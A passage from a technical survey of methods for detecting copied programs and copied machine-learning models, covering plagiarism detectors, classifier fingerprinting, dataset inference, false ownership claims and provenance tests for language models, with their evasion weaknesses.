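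### How LoPD searches for a difference

*Deviation-Based Obfuscation-Resilient Program Equivalence Checking with Application to Software Plagiarism Detection*, by Ming, Zhang and colleagues, takes the opposite approach with a tool called LoPD, which searches for an input on which the two programs behave differently. LoPD rules out copying if it finds such an input and reports plagiarism if it finds none after many attempts.

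LoPD starts with an input and compares the answers. If they are equal, it looks at the path each program took, meaning the sequence of instructions it executed. It works out a condition that describes every input leading down that path to that answer. Call the conditions F_P for the original and F_S for the suspect. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a new input that satisfies

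(F_P and not F_S) or (F_S and not F_P).

Such an input changes the path of one program but not the other. In an example from the paper, the first program returns 2 if n > 0 and 1 otherwise, while the second returns 2 if n > 1 and 1 otherwise. Both return 1 for n = 0. The solver finds n = 1, which changes only the first program's path.

The loop and the formula differ in this way too. The loop runs five times for n = 5 and six times for n = 6, while the formula executes the same instructions for both. But a copier could also create such a difference by splitting one path into two that do the same work, so LoPD checks whether the loop's two paths would give the same result for the same input. With n = 6, five rounds give 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20 and six rounds give 21. The paths do different work, so LoPD reports that neither program is a disguised copy of the other.

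Ming and colleagues made 11 versions of each of ten programs, using different compiler settings and disguises. LoPD compared all 550 pairs of versions of the same program and found no real difference within 100 attempts per pair. They also tested Ford-Fulkerson and push-relabel, two methods of calculating the largest possible flow through a network. Like the loop and the formula, these methods always give the same answer, but LoPD found a real difference in their paths in all 30 attempts.

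LoPD is easy to evade by hand, though. A copier who fixes one bug or adds one function creates a real difference, and LoPD may then report that the programs are not equivalent. Ming and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing each difference to a person, who can decide whether to continue the search. They designed LoPD to detect automatic disguises because they thought disguising a program by hand would probably take more work than writing a new one.

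Some automatic disguises also cause trouble. A tool called Code Virtualizer translates parts of a program into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter to run them, which makes the conditions much longer. With 30% of the code translated, the solver finished within its ten-minute limit for only two of the ten programs. However, six of the programs no longer worked at that level, so a copier who uses this disguise risks breaking the program.

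### Why no tool can always decide equivalence

No tool, including LoPD, can determine for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same. Suppose a checker could. For any program P and input x, we could write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then adds up the numbers from 1 to n with the loop. Q gives the same answers as the loop if P eventually stops on x, and never answers if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether P stops on x by comparing Q with the loop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P and x, so the checker can't exist.

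Ming and colleagues cite a more general result, Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide in all cases whether a given program has it.

It can still be possible to settle whether two particular programs are equivalent. If they give different results on even one input, they are not equivalent, and a mathematician can prove that the loop and the formula agree for every positive n. But when LoPD finds no difference, its solver may have missed one. Trying more inputs reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. Even a perfect equivalence checker would not detect copying, because it would correctly declare the loop and the formula equivalent even if neither was copied from the other.

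### How CoP compares blocks by their logic

Luo, Ming and colleagues (2017), in *Semantics-Based Obfuscation-Resilient Binary Code Similarity Comparison*, present CoP, a tool that analyses compiled programs without running them. CoP measures how similar two programs are instead of giving a yes or no, so one small change isn't enough to rule out copying. It divides each program into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that always run together from start to finish. For each block, it derives a formula for each output in terms of the block's inputs.

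Suppose a block in the original computes p = a + b and q = a − b. A disguised version computes five things:

u = x + 10, v = y − 10, s = u + v, t = x − y, r = x + 1

The two tens cancel, so s equals x + y. If x stands for a and y for b, then s equals p and t equals q. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical statements, confirms this. Both of the original's outputs match an output in the suspect, so the similarity of the blocks is 2/2, or 100%. As in VaPD, extra calculations such as r don't lower the score.

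CoP treats two blocks as equivalent if the score is above 70%. It then follows paths through both programs and finds the longest common subsequence of blocks, rather than of values.

Luo and colleagues applied 13 disguises, one at a time, to a web server called thttpd. CoP gave the copies scores between 86% and 100%. Its lowest score was for control-flow flattening, where two tools that compare compiled instructions gave scores of 5% and 3%. When the disguise mixed the code of separate functions together, CoP gave the copy 89%, while MOSS gave it 45% and JPlag 40%.

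Independently written web servers scored below 2%. Luo and colleagues attribute the small overlap to blocks that happen to do the same thing, such as the body of a loop that adds up numbers. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only four servers.

### BPlag and student programs

VaPD, LoPD and CoP suit disputes between companies, where an investigator has compiled programs and plenty of time for each pair. A teacher has source code, many submissions and usually no set of inputs that runs every part of each program. BPlag, which Cheers and colleagues designed for Java assignments, needs no test inputs because it uses symbolic execution, which simulates each program with symbols in place of numbers. When the simulation reaches a condition such as n > 0, it follows both branches separately.

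BPlag repeats each loop at most three times and each recursive function at most twice, so the simulation always ends. Because it works directly from the source code, it can also analyse at least part of many submissions that would not compile.

For each path through a program, BPlag draws a graph of three things:

- the data, including which objects contain which other data
- the calculations that turn some values into others
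- the calls to functions from Java's libraries, with the data that goes in and comes out

In the paper's example, a program joins a password to a random string and passes the result to a hash function. The graph links the user's record to the password and the string, both to the joined text, and that text to the function call. The graph doesn't record the order of independent steps, so fetching the random string before the password wouldn't change it.

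To compare two programs, BPlag matches each graph of one with the most similar graph of the other and averages the similarities. In the summing example, running the loop three times gives a graph with three additions and three subtractions, as well as the comparisons with 0. The formula's graph has one addition, one multiplication and one division. Renaming the variables or turning the "while" loop into a "for" loop would change neither graph.

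Cheers and colleagues compared BPlag with five widely used detectors. BPlag was better at recognising disguised copies and more accurate overall, but less efficient.

They expect that evading BPlag would take a lot of work. In an earlier study, they found that a student using the automatic editing functions of ordinary programming software could restructure a whole assignment in one to two hours, after which current detectors would no longer flag it. Writing a major assignment honestly takes at least ten hours. To evade BPlag, the student would have to rewrite much of the program, changing how it organises its data, how it calculates and which library functions it calls.

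That argument is much weaker now that a coding agent can do the rewriting. Ming and colleagues rely on the same kind of argument when they leave out disguises made by hand. The researchers tested all four tools before coding agents were available, so we can learn little from the results about programs that an agent has redesigned. If an agent replaced the loop with the formula, VaPD would find that the two programs had only the answer in common.

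### Practical limits

VaPD and LoPD need inputs that both programs accept, which can be a problem even when the copied code is identical. Jhi and colleagues give the example of an image-analysis library that the original uses to recognise faces and the copy uses to recognise movements. No natural input would make the two programs run the library in the same way.

This is most common when a copier takes only part of a program. VaPD lets the owner mark the part that was probably stolen and collects values only from there, but Jhi and colleagues have not tested this thoroughly on real software. Ming and colleagues tried a similar approach with ten programs that openly use functions from well-known libraries. They recorded what each program passed to the library function and gave the same data to the original library. LoPD found no difference in any of the ten cases. The start and end of the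 library function were clear in these tests, but a copier could hide them.

Very small programs don't contain enough evidence to show whether one was copied from the other. If the formula is the original and the loop is the suspect, VaPD finds one of the formula's three values in the loop's list and reports 33%, although the same pair scored only 10% with the roles reversed. A short list can easily match part of a longer one by chance. Ming and colleagues warn that LoPD could mistake two different sorting methods for copies of each other.

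Programs that do several things at once cause a different problem. Each activity is called a thread, and the order in which the operating system runs the threads' steps can change from one run to the next. If n threads take k steps each, the number of possible orders is (nk)! / (k!)ⁿ. Two threads of five steps can run in 252 orders, and eight such threads in about 2 × 10³¹. Tian and colleagues used two existing detectors to compare repeated runs of one small program on the same input. The runs scored 1.0 against each other with one thread but about 0.47 with eight, so a detector could fail to recognise two runs of the same program as a match.

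Their remedy is to compare each thread's records separately, because the order of steps within a thread changes very little. They tested it on 418 versions of 35 programs, and it withstood most attempts to disguise copied code. *Plagiarism Detection of Multi-Threaded Programs by Mining Behavioral motifs* describes a later method that looks for characteristic patterns in the records and did better on 234 versions.

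Comparing runs is also slow, whereas JPlag can check a whole class's submissions in seconds. Recording every instruction made VaPD's emulator 56 times slower than normal, and using the arrows to compare two versions of GCC took up to four and a half hours. LoPD needed up to three hours for 100 attempts on one pair of programs, although it usually found a difference between unrelated programs within five minutes.

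## Recognising copied image classifiers by their answers

Researchers began applying behavioural comparison to neural networks in 2019, starting with image classifiers. An image classifier gives an image one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Most of the tests below used CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

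Labels on ordinary photographs are poor evidence of copying because accurate classifiers mostly agree even when they are independent, just as correct sorting programs produce the same output. Two classifiers that are each right 92% of the time must agree on at least 84% of the photographs. Researchers therefore looked for unusual images on which a copy would still agree with the source but an independent model would not. Software researchers set the same two requirements for a birthmark.

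### Images near the decision boundary

A classifier calculates a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Suppose someone changes a photograph of a cat little by little until the classifier labels it "dog". At some point, the scores for "cat" and "dog" are equal. The images for which the two highest scores are tied form the classifier's decision boundary. Training largely determines how the classifier labels the training photographs, but the boundary between them could still run in many different places. Two classifiers trained separately can therefore have very different boundaries, even if they are equally accurate.

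Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, used the boundary to identify copies. Let Z_i(x) be the source's score for label i on image x. The image is on the boundary if, for some pair of labels i and j,

Z_i(x) = Z_j(x) ≥ Z_t(x) for every other label t.

In its most successful version, IPGuard starts with a training photograph that the source labels i, and takes as j the label with the lowest score. It then adjusts the pixels to minimise

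max(0, Z_i(x) − Z_j(x) + k) + max(0, Z_t(x) − Z_i(x)), where t is now the highest-scoring label other than i and j.

Suppose k = 2 and the scores are 5 for "cat" (i), 1 for "truck" (j) and 3 for "dog". The first term is 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 and the second is 0. IPGuard changes the image until the scores are, say, 4, 6 and 3, which makes both terms 0. The source now labels the image "truck", but only by a small margin. A larger k puts the image further past the boundary, which makes both derived and independent models more likely to give it the same label.

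IPGuard makes 100 such images and sends them to the suspect model. The matching rate is the fraction of these images that get the same label from both models. The owner needs only the suspect's labels, not its probabilities.

| Dataset | Matching rate, derived models | Matching rate, independent models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71–100% (15 models) | 0–9% (80 models) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99–100% (14 models) | 0–2% (80 models) |
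| ImageNet | 90–100% (10 models) | 0–1% (10 models) |

Cao and colleagues made the derived models by fine-tuning, replacing the last layer with random weights and retraining, or pruning, which lowered accuracy by up to three percentage points. The most heavily pruned model had the lowest rate of these, 71%. For each CIFAR dataset, 50 of the independent models had the same architecture and training photographs as the source and differed only in their initialisation. We would expect these models to resemble the source most, so the low rates for independent models are convincing.

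The method suits derived models because they start with the source's weights, and so with its boundary, which fine-tuning and pruning usually move only a little. A student starts with random weights and learns the source's labels for the images the copier sent, but few of those images are close enough to the boundary to determine its exact position. Cao and colleagues did not test students, and named distillation as a possible way to evade IPGuard.

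### Images that fool only the source and its students

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, tested IPGuard on student models. The students gave the expected label for 17.6% of IPGuard's images, and independent models did so for 16.3%, so the matching rate hardly distinguished the two groups.

Lukas and colleagues' own method uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong label. Many examples made for one classifier also fool others, a property called transferability. Lukas and colleagues looked for examples that transfer to the source's students but not to independent models, and called them conferrable. They expected such examples to exist because a student learns from the source's labels, including its mistakes, while an independent model learns from the correct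 labels.

Let Transfer(M, x; t) be the share of the models in a group M that give image x the wrong label t. With S as a group of students and R as a group of independent models, the conferrability score is

Confer(S, R, x; t) = Transfer(S, x; t) × (1 − Transfer(R, x; t)).

The owner trains 18 students and 18 independent models, joins them into one large network and uses it to work out how to change each image. An image's score is the share of students it fools multiplied by the share of independent models it doesn't fool, so an image that fools 15 students and 6 independent models scores 15/18 × 12/18, or about 0.56. Only images that score at least 0.95 join the fingerprint. These images must fool every student and no independent model, because a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or about 0.94.

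Students and independent models were harder to tell apart when the owner had not trained them. With the smallest changes to the images, new students gave the expected label 85% of the time and new independent models 42%. With the largest changes, the rates were 98% and 75%. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Lukas and colleagues attribute part of the independent models' high agreement to similarities between classes. The expected label for an altered cat image is often "dog", and an independent model that gets a cat wrong is also likely to answer "dog".

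Students still agreed with the source more often than independent models did, by about 30 percentage points at one of the smaller settings. That was enough to rank every student in a small test above every independent model. The AUC, the usual measure of such a ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so guessing would give 0.5. Conferrable examples had an AUC of 1.0, and IPGuard had 0.63.

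The fingerprint survived four kinds of fine-tuning, pruning, changes of architecture and three published ways of training a student from queries. Two other methods removed it. In adversarial training, the copier trains the student on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image no longer alter its label. This reduced agreement to 15%, far below the 75% threshold. In the second method, the copier takes a model already trained on ImageNet photographs and continues training it on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the source. Both students were slightly more accurate than the source, classifying 89.8% and 89.6% of test images correctly, compared with 89.3%.

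### DeepJudge's six distances

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, argue that a copier can too easily remove any single property, so their tool, DeepJudge, measures several. Two of its six distances need only the suspect's answers:

- **Robustness distance.** The owner makes a set T of adversarial examples that fool the source. Rob(f, T) is the share of them that model f labels correctly. The distance is |Rob(suspect, T) − Rob(source, T)|.
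- **Jensen–Shannon distance.** If the two models give an image the probabilities p and p̂, and q is the average of the two, the distance is ½[K(p, q) + K(p̂, q)], averaged over all the images. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap.

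The other four need white-box access, because they compare activations. Neuron output distance is the average absolute difference, across inputs, between the outputs of the same hidden neuron in the two models. Neuron activation distance makes the same comparison after replacing each output with 1 if it is above a set level and 0 otherwise. Layer output distance is the average length of the difference between a layer's output vectors in the two models, and layer activation distance averages the neuron activation distances across a layer.

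To set a threshold for each distance, DeepJudge measures how far a group of independent models is from the source. It calculates a lower bound on that distance with 99% confidence, then multiplies it by 0.9 for the two black-box distances or 0.6 for the others. DeepJudge declares the suspect a copy if more than half of the suspect's distances from the source are at or below their thresholds. If only the two black-box distances are available, both must be at or below their thresholds.

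The table shows the black-box results for CIFAR-10. The source model was 84.8% accurate, and the thresholds were 0.816 for robustness distance and 0.537 for Jensen–Shannon distance.

| Suspect | Accuracy | Robustness distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived model, all layers fine-tuned | 79.9% | 0.192 | 0.162 | Copy |
| Derived model, 60% of weights pruned | 81.1% | 0.318 | 0.233 | Copy |
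| Student trained on similar images | 74.4% | 0.715 | 0.436 | Copy |
| Student trained on images made from random noise | 67.1% | 0.144 | 0.249 | Copy |
| Student trained on variations of a few test images | 40.3% | 0.497 | 0.541 | Not a copy |
| Derived model with adversarial training | 74.5% | 0.939 | 0.637 | Not a copy |
| Independent, same training images | 84.2% | 0.920 | 0.603 | Not a copy |
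| Independent, different training images | 84.9% | 0.926 | 0.615 | Not a copy |

DeepJudge missed one student model, but that model was too inaccurate to be much use to a copier. Its correct verdicts on the independent models are weaker evidence than they look, because Chen and colleagues used those same models to set the thresholds. The large gap between the independent models and the fine-tuned and pruned ones is more informative.

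Adversarial training disguises the copy by raising its robustness distance from the source. The source gets almost none of the examples in T right, since the owner made them to fool it, so the distance is roughly the share that the suspect gets right. Adversarial training raises that share, though it also reduced the copy's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues detected the copy again by making new examples from photographs on which the source had been less certain. The white-box distances detected it without any change. Its neuron output distance was 0.68, well below the threshold of 1.79, while independent models scored about 3.1.

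However, the white-box distances compare neurons by their position. If a copier shuffled the hidden neurons, as Zhu and colleagues describe, the investigator would compare the wrong pairs unless they first worked out which neurons correspond. None of the four disguises that Chen and colleagues designed against DeepJudge involves shuffling neurons.

Chen and colleagues also found that IPGuard missed models with all layers fine-tuned or only 20% of weights pruned, although Cao and colleagues had reported matching rates of 100% for similar models. One possible reason is the choice of k. Chen and colleagues set it to 10 for every dataset. Cao and colleagues used the value that best separated the models they tested, but an owner can't tune k on an unknown copy.

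### Dataset inference

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, look for traces of the owner's training data instead of the source's boundary. They argue that every copy must contain some information from that data, whether the copier took the weights, trained a student or stole the data. The prediction margin, which is the distance from an image to a classifier's boundary, tends to be larger for images the classifier was trained on than for new ones.

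Maini and colleagues first show why with a simple classifier. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, some numbers that indicate the label, and D random numbers with variance σ² that are unrelated to it. The classifier learns by multiplying each training example by its label and adding up the results, so its weights include the random numbers of every training example. When it scores a training example again, it multiplies that example's random numbers by their copy in the weights, which adds Dσ² to the margin on average. A new example's random numbers have no copy in the weights, so they add nothing on average.

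The effect is too weak to show whether the classifier trained on any one image, but it adds up over several. For a real classifier, the owner can estimate the margin from labels alone with a method called Blind Walk, which adds random noise to an image in equal steps until the label changes, and records the distance. It does this 30 times per image, with different noise each time. The owner then trains a small network on the source's 30 distances for each image, so that it gives private training images lower scores than public ones.

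To test a suspect, the owner measures the same distances on it and compares the average scores. The effect size is

Δμ = (average score on public images) − (average score on private images).

The null hypothesis is that the suspect's scores are not lower on the private images. The verdict is "stolen" if the p-value is small and "inconclusive" otherwise. The results below used 10 private images and Blind Walk.

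| Suspect | CIFAR-10: Δμ | p-value | CIFAR-100: Δμ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 1.82 | 10⁻⁴² | 1.97 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.84 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.42 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| New architecture trained on the stolen data | 1.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.47 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Student trained on the owner's images | 0.78 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Student trained on other images, from probabilities | 1.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 | 10⁻¹ |
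| Student trained on other images, from labels | 1.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 | 10⁻¹ |
| Student trained on synthetic images | 0.41 | 10⁻² | 0.41 | 10⁻² |
| Independent model | −0.40 | 0.675 | −1.79 | 1 |

Unlike IPGuard, dataset inference detected several kinds of student. The evidence was weakest for students that never trained on the owner's images, and two of those results on CIFAR-100 were inconclusive. Testing more images strengthens the evidence, and in most cases fewer than 50 were enough for a p-value of 0.01. But testing 100 images can take up to 30,000 queries, and the owner has to send private data to the suspect's operator.

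### When dataset inference accuses an independent model

The table includes only one independent model per dataset. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that Maini and colleagues had trained this model on the same public images that the test compares with the private ones. The model therefore had larger margins on the public images, which explains the negative effect sizes and made a false accusation very unlikely.

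Szyller and colleagues ran a fairer experiment. They randomly split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half and trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other. The 10,000 test images served as the public set. The independent model had an effect size of 1.14, compared with 1.62 for the owner's model, and a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. The test therefore classified it as stolen, although the two models shared no training images. On CIFAR-100, the independent model's p-value was about 10⁻².

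Using more private images made the false accusation stronger. A larger sample cannot correct a null hypothesis that is wrong for innocent models.

Szyller and colleagues explain the result by showing that models trained on data from the same source tend to have similar margins. That doesn't fully account for it, because the independent model had trained on neither the owner's images nor the public ones, so its margins should have been similar on both. Perhaps the two halves of the training set resemble each other more than they resemble the test set, in which case the test for copying partly detected a difference between the datasets.

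They also calculated the risk for the simple classifier. If the owner trains on m examples and reveals k of them, the probability of a false accusation is about

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With D = 10 and m = 50,000, this is 49% if the owner reveals 10 examples and still 31% if the owner reveals 10,000. A much larger D would reduce the risk, but in the setting analysed it would also make the classifier inaccurate.

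This problem could easily arise in practice, because two companies might buy training data from the same vendor or collect similar data because they work in the same narrow field. Szyller and colleagues tried training the owner's small network on more data and making it larger, but the p-values for the independent model stayed at about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷. They suggest that comparing the suspect with many other models trained on similar data might help, but they did not test this.

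Dataset inference can also miss a real theft. When a copier stole the entire dataset and used adversarial training, the p-values rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, both inconclusive. The accuracy of the copier's model fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Adding more noise during the test did not restore detection.

### Accusers who manufacture evidence

All these tests assume that the owner follows the procedure honestly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, asked what happens when the accuser cheats. In their setup, an accuser gives a judge a set of images, each paired with the wrong label that a copy should return. The judge sends the images to the suspect model and upholds the claim if the share of answers matching those labels is above a threshold.

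The accuser must also have published a dated cryptographic commitment to the images before the suspect model's maker published one for the model. A commitment is a record that fixes the contents without revealing them. This order stops the accuser from studying a rival's finished model and choosing images to match it.

A dishonest accuser can get around this with ordinary transferable adversarial examples. The accuser trains a model on data similar to what a rival is likely to use, alters, say, a photograph of a cat until the model labels it "truck", and commits to the image. A model that a rival later trains independently may well label it "truck" too. To fake a set of conferrable examples, the accuser only has to skip the step that stops them from fooling independent models.

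Liu and colleagues tested this attack on conferrable examples, dataset inference and three schemes that rely on planted marks. With realistic settings, the false claims succeeded against every scheme and every model tested, including the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service.

The judge's threshold offers limited protection against false claims. The judge could set it at the highest score among some independent models, at the lowest score among some known students, or at an average of both groups. A high threshold makes false claims harder, but it lets a copier escape detection by changing the copy slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice. They conclude that preventing false claims in such schemes is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples.

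*FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar false claims against three fingerprinting methods. The attack made innocent models appear about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. The paper proposes a "targeted fingerprint" as a defence.

A judge could also test the accuser's images on models known not to be copied from the source. Images crafted to fool models in general would fool many of these, which would expose the accuser. However, the judge would have to find or train suitable models for each claim instead of setting one threshold in advance.

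### A simple test based on shared mistakes

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, looked for shared mistakes, as a teacher does when checking two programs for copying. Their test takes ordinary images that the source model mislabels and checks whether the suspect model gives them the same wrong labels. It needs no adversarial examples and no extra models to create the images.

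They prove a lower bound on how often an independent model will disagree with the source on such images. Let α be the source's accuracy, α′ the suspect's accuracy and δ the share of all images on which the two disagree. If the source is right and the suspect disagrees, the suspect must be wrong, which happens on at most 1 − α′ of all images. The remaining disagreements must fall on the source's mistakes, which make up 1 − α of all images. The rate of disagreement on those mistakes is therefore at least

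(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α).

If the source is 90% accurate, the suspect is 95% accurate and they disagree on 8% of all images, they must disagree on at least (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.10 = 30% of the images the source gets wrong. An unchanged copy would never disagree. The source's mistakes therefore separate an independent model from a copy much better than random images, on which the independent model would disagree only 8% of the time. The bound does not cover fine-tuned or otherwise altered copies.

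Godinot and colleagues compared this test with published fingerprints, including IPGuard and DeepJudge, on two existing benchmarks. They measured the share of copies each method detected while wrongly flagging at most 5% of independent models. The simple test did as well as the best published methods on one benchmark and on a dog-breed dataset from the other, and better on a flower dataset. Starting some existing methods from images the source had got wrong, instead of the usual ones, could also raise their detection rates by about ten percentage points.

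They conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks. The unrelated models in a benchmark may have been trained on an entirely different dataset, which makes them much easier to tell from copies than the model Szyller and colleagues trained on the other half of CIFAR-10.

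## Testing whether a language model was fine-tuned from another

A language model is also a kind of classifier, because given any opening text, it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Several ideas from work on image classifiers therefore carry over. The main difference is that two good language models can finish the same sentence differently.

Nikolić and colleagues use this freedom to test whether a suspect model was derived from another. They assume that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to answer legal questions has no reason to change how the model finishes a sentence about surgeons.

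### How the provenance test works

The tester needs only black-box access. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence of 5 to 20 words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", where the next word could be "operation" or "procedure". The tester avoids openings like "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue the same way.

The source and the suspect get the same T prompts, and the tester compares only the first token of each reply. This should be the model's most probable token. If a service draws its tokens at random, the tester can repeat the prompt and take the most frequent one. The similarity of the two models is

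μ = (number of prompts on which both give the same token) / T.

The tester also measures the suspect's similarity μᵢ to several control models, because no fixed value of μ proves copying. The controls should have abilities similar to the source's, and the suspect must not descend from any of them. For each control, the null hypothesis is that μ is no greater than μᵢ. The verdict is "derived" only if the test rejects this hypothesis for every control.

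The test uses a z-test, which measures the gap between two proportions against the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2q(1 − q)/T), where q is the average of μ and μᵢ.

Every extra control adds another chance of a false positive, so the Holm–Bonferroni method makes the limits on the p-values stricter as the number of controls grows. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/m, the next smallest no more than 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

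### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company suspects that a rival fine-tuned its model. It sends 1,000 prompts to both models and to three controls.

| Model | Same token as the suspect | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 620 | | | |
| Control A | 560 | 2.73 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Control B | 480 | 6.29 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.025 |
| Control C | 350 | 12.1 | 10⁻³³ | 0.017 |

For control A, q is 0.59 and the denominator is √(2 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 1,000), or about 0.022, so z = 0.06 / 0.022 ≈ 2.73. If the suspect were equally likely to agree with the source and with A, the source would lead by 60 prompts or more in about three of every thousand tests. All three p-values are below their limits, so the verdict is "derived".

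Now suppose the company adds a control D, which matches the suspect on 600 prompts. For D, z is 0.92 and the p-value is 0.18. This single failure means the test no longer classifies the suspect as derived, although neither the suspect nor the source has changed. Any control with about 585 or more matches would have the same effect.

Whether the new verdict is right depends on where D came from, which we can't tell from the match counts. If D's makers trained it independently on much the same web pages as the source, its 600 matches show that 620 is not unusual. But if they secretly fine-tuned D from the source, D is a second copy, and using it as a control makes the test miss the first.

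Sending more prompts doesn't solve this. If the suspect still agreed with the source on 62% of prompts and with D on 60% after 10,000 prompts, z would be 2.9 and the verdict would again be "derived". Chance would be a poor explanation for the source's lead, but the suspect's training data might have been slightly closer to the source's than to D's.

An accuser who chooses the controls could also leave out both A and D, which would make the case look overwhelming. The other side should therefore be able to propose its own controls.

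### Accuracy on public models

Nikolić and colleagues presented the test in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They tried it on two collections of models from Hugging Face, with more than 600 models between them. The first has 10 popular models of 1 to 4 billion weights that their developers trained from scratch, and 10 fine-tuned versions of each. The second has 57 smaller models trained from scratch, 383 models derived from others, and some with no known parent. For this collection, the researchers sometimes had to infer the parent from a model's name, description or weights, so some of the labels may be wrong.

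In the main experiment, the test had to find a model's parent without being given a candidate. It picked the most similar of the models trained from scratch and checked whether that model was significantly more similar than all the others. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct (precision), and it found the parent of 80–90% of the derived models (recall).

Precision does not measure how often the test would wrongly identify an independent model as fine-tuned from another. Every suspect in the first collection descended from one of the ten candidates, so every error there was a wrong choice of parent. The second collection includes models with no known parent, but its precision figure combines both kinds of error.

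When the researchers named a possible parent in advance, precision rose to almost 100%. But they chose the wrong parents at random, and the test would rarely confuse a random model with the true parent. A real accuser suspects a particular model because it resembles their own, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to real cases.

In the second collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The larger sample also detects small similarities unrelated to descent, as in the example with control D.

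Choosing prompts carefully can reduce the number needed. The researchers generated 64 prompts at a time and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. 500 prompts chosen this way did about as well as 3,000 ordinary ones. However, the chosen prompts aren't independent of each other, so the test's usual statistical guarantee doesn't apply.

The choice of controls mattered much more. With four controls picked at random, precision was 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which includes specialised models for fields such as medicine and programming. If all the controls are general chatbots, two programming models will resemble each other more than they resemble the controls, even if neither was fine-tuned from the other.

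Some errors remain no matter how many prompts the tester sends. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second. In the other cases, the derived model had moved closer to a different model. Unrelated training runs can also produce very similar models. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, two early OpenAI models, gave the same token on 64% of prompts, although neither is derived from the other. The average for pairs of models trained from scratch was 33%.

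### Models trained on the same data

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how much shared training data contributes to similarity. They gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 open models and listed the 20 most probable next tokens for each prompt, calculated near the last layer. The overlap between two lists is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. The table shows the average overlap for different kinds of model pairs.

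| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its documented parent | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Models that shared only their data were at least as similar as models that shared weights. Subtracting the overlap from common vocabulary brings the top two figures closer together, at 0.35 and 0.33, but doesn't change their order. Three pairs is a very small sample, and the three in the top row all come from one model family, Pythia. But other organisations' models trained on the same collection of text also resembled Pythia far more than unrelated models did, even when they had a different architecture.

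This directly supports Kuditipudi and colleagues' warning that independent models can behave more alike than a model and its derivatives. A fair provenance test therefore needs, as controls, independent models trained on data similar to the source model's. If a commercial model's training data is secret, it may be impossible to identify such models.

Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models. The true parent was always among the two most similar of 33 candidates, but it ranked first only once. In two cases, a chat version of the same parent ranked first, which would hardly matter to an owner who had made both versions. But in another case, the closest match was a different DeepSeek model with a different parent. The researchers recommend using the method to narrow down the candidates, not as proof by itself.

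### Checking what an online service is running

An online AI service can also deceive its customers by advertising one model and running a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers inconsistent with the original weights.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) distinguishes auditing an API from establishing a model's origin. Both tasks compare answers, but a test of origin should still recognise a model after someone has quantized or fine-tuned it, while an audit should often flag these changes because the customer is not getting the advertised model.

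Some differences don't matter to an auditor. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit meant to flag a different base model but not a legitimate change in temperature, which controls how randomly the service draws tokens.

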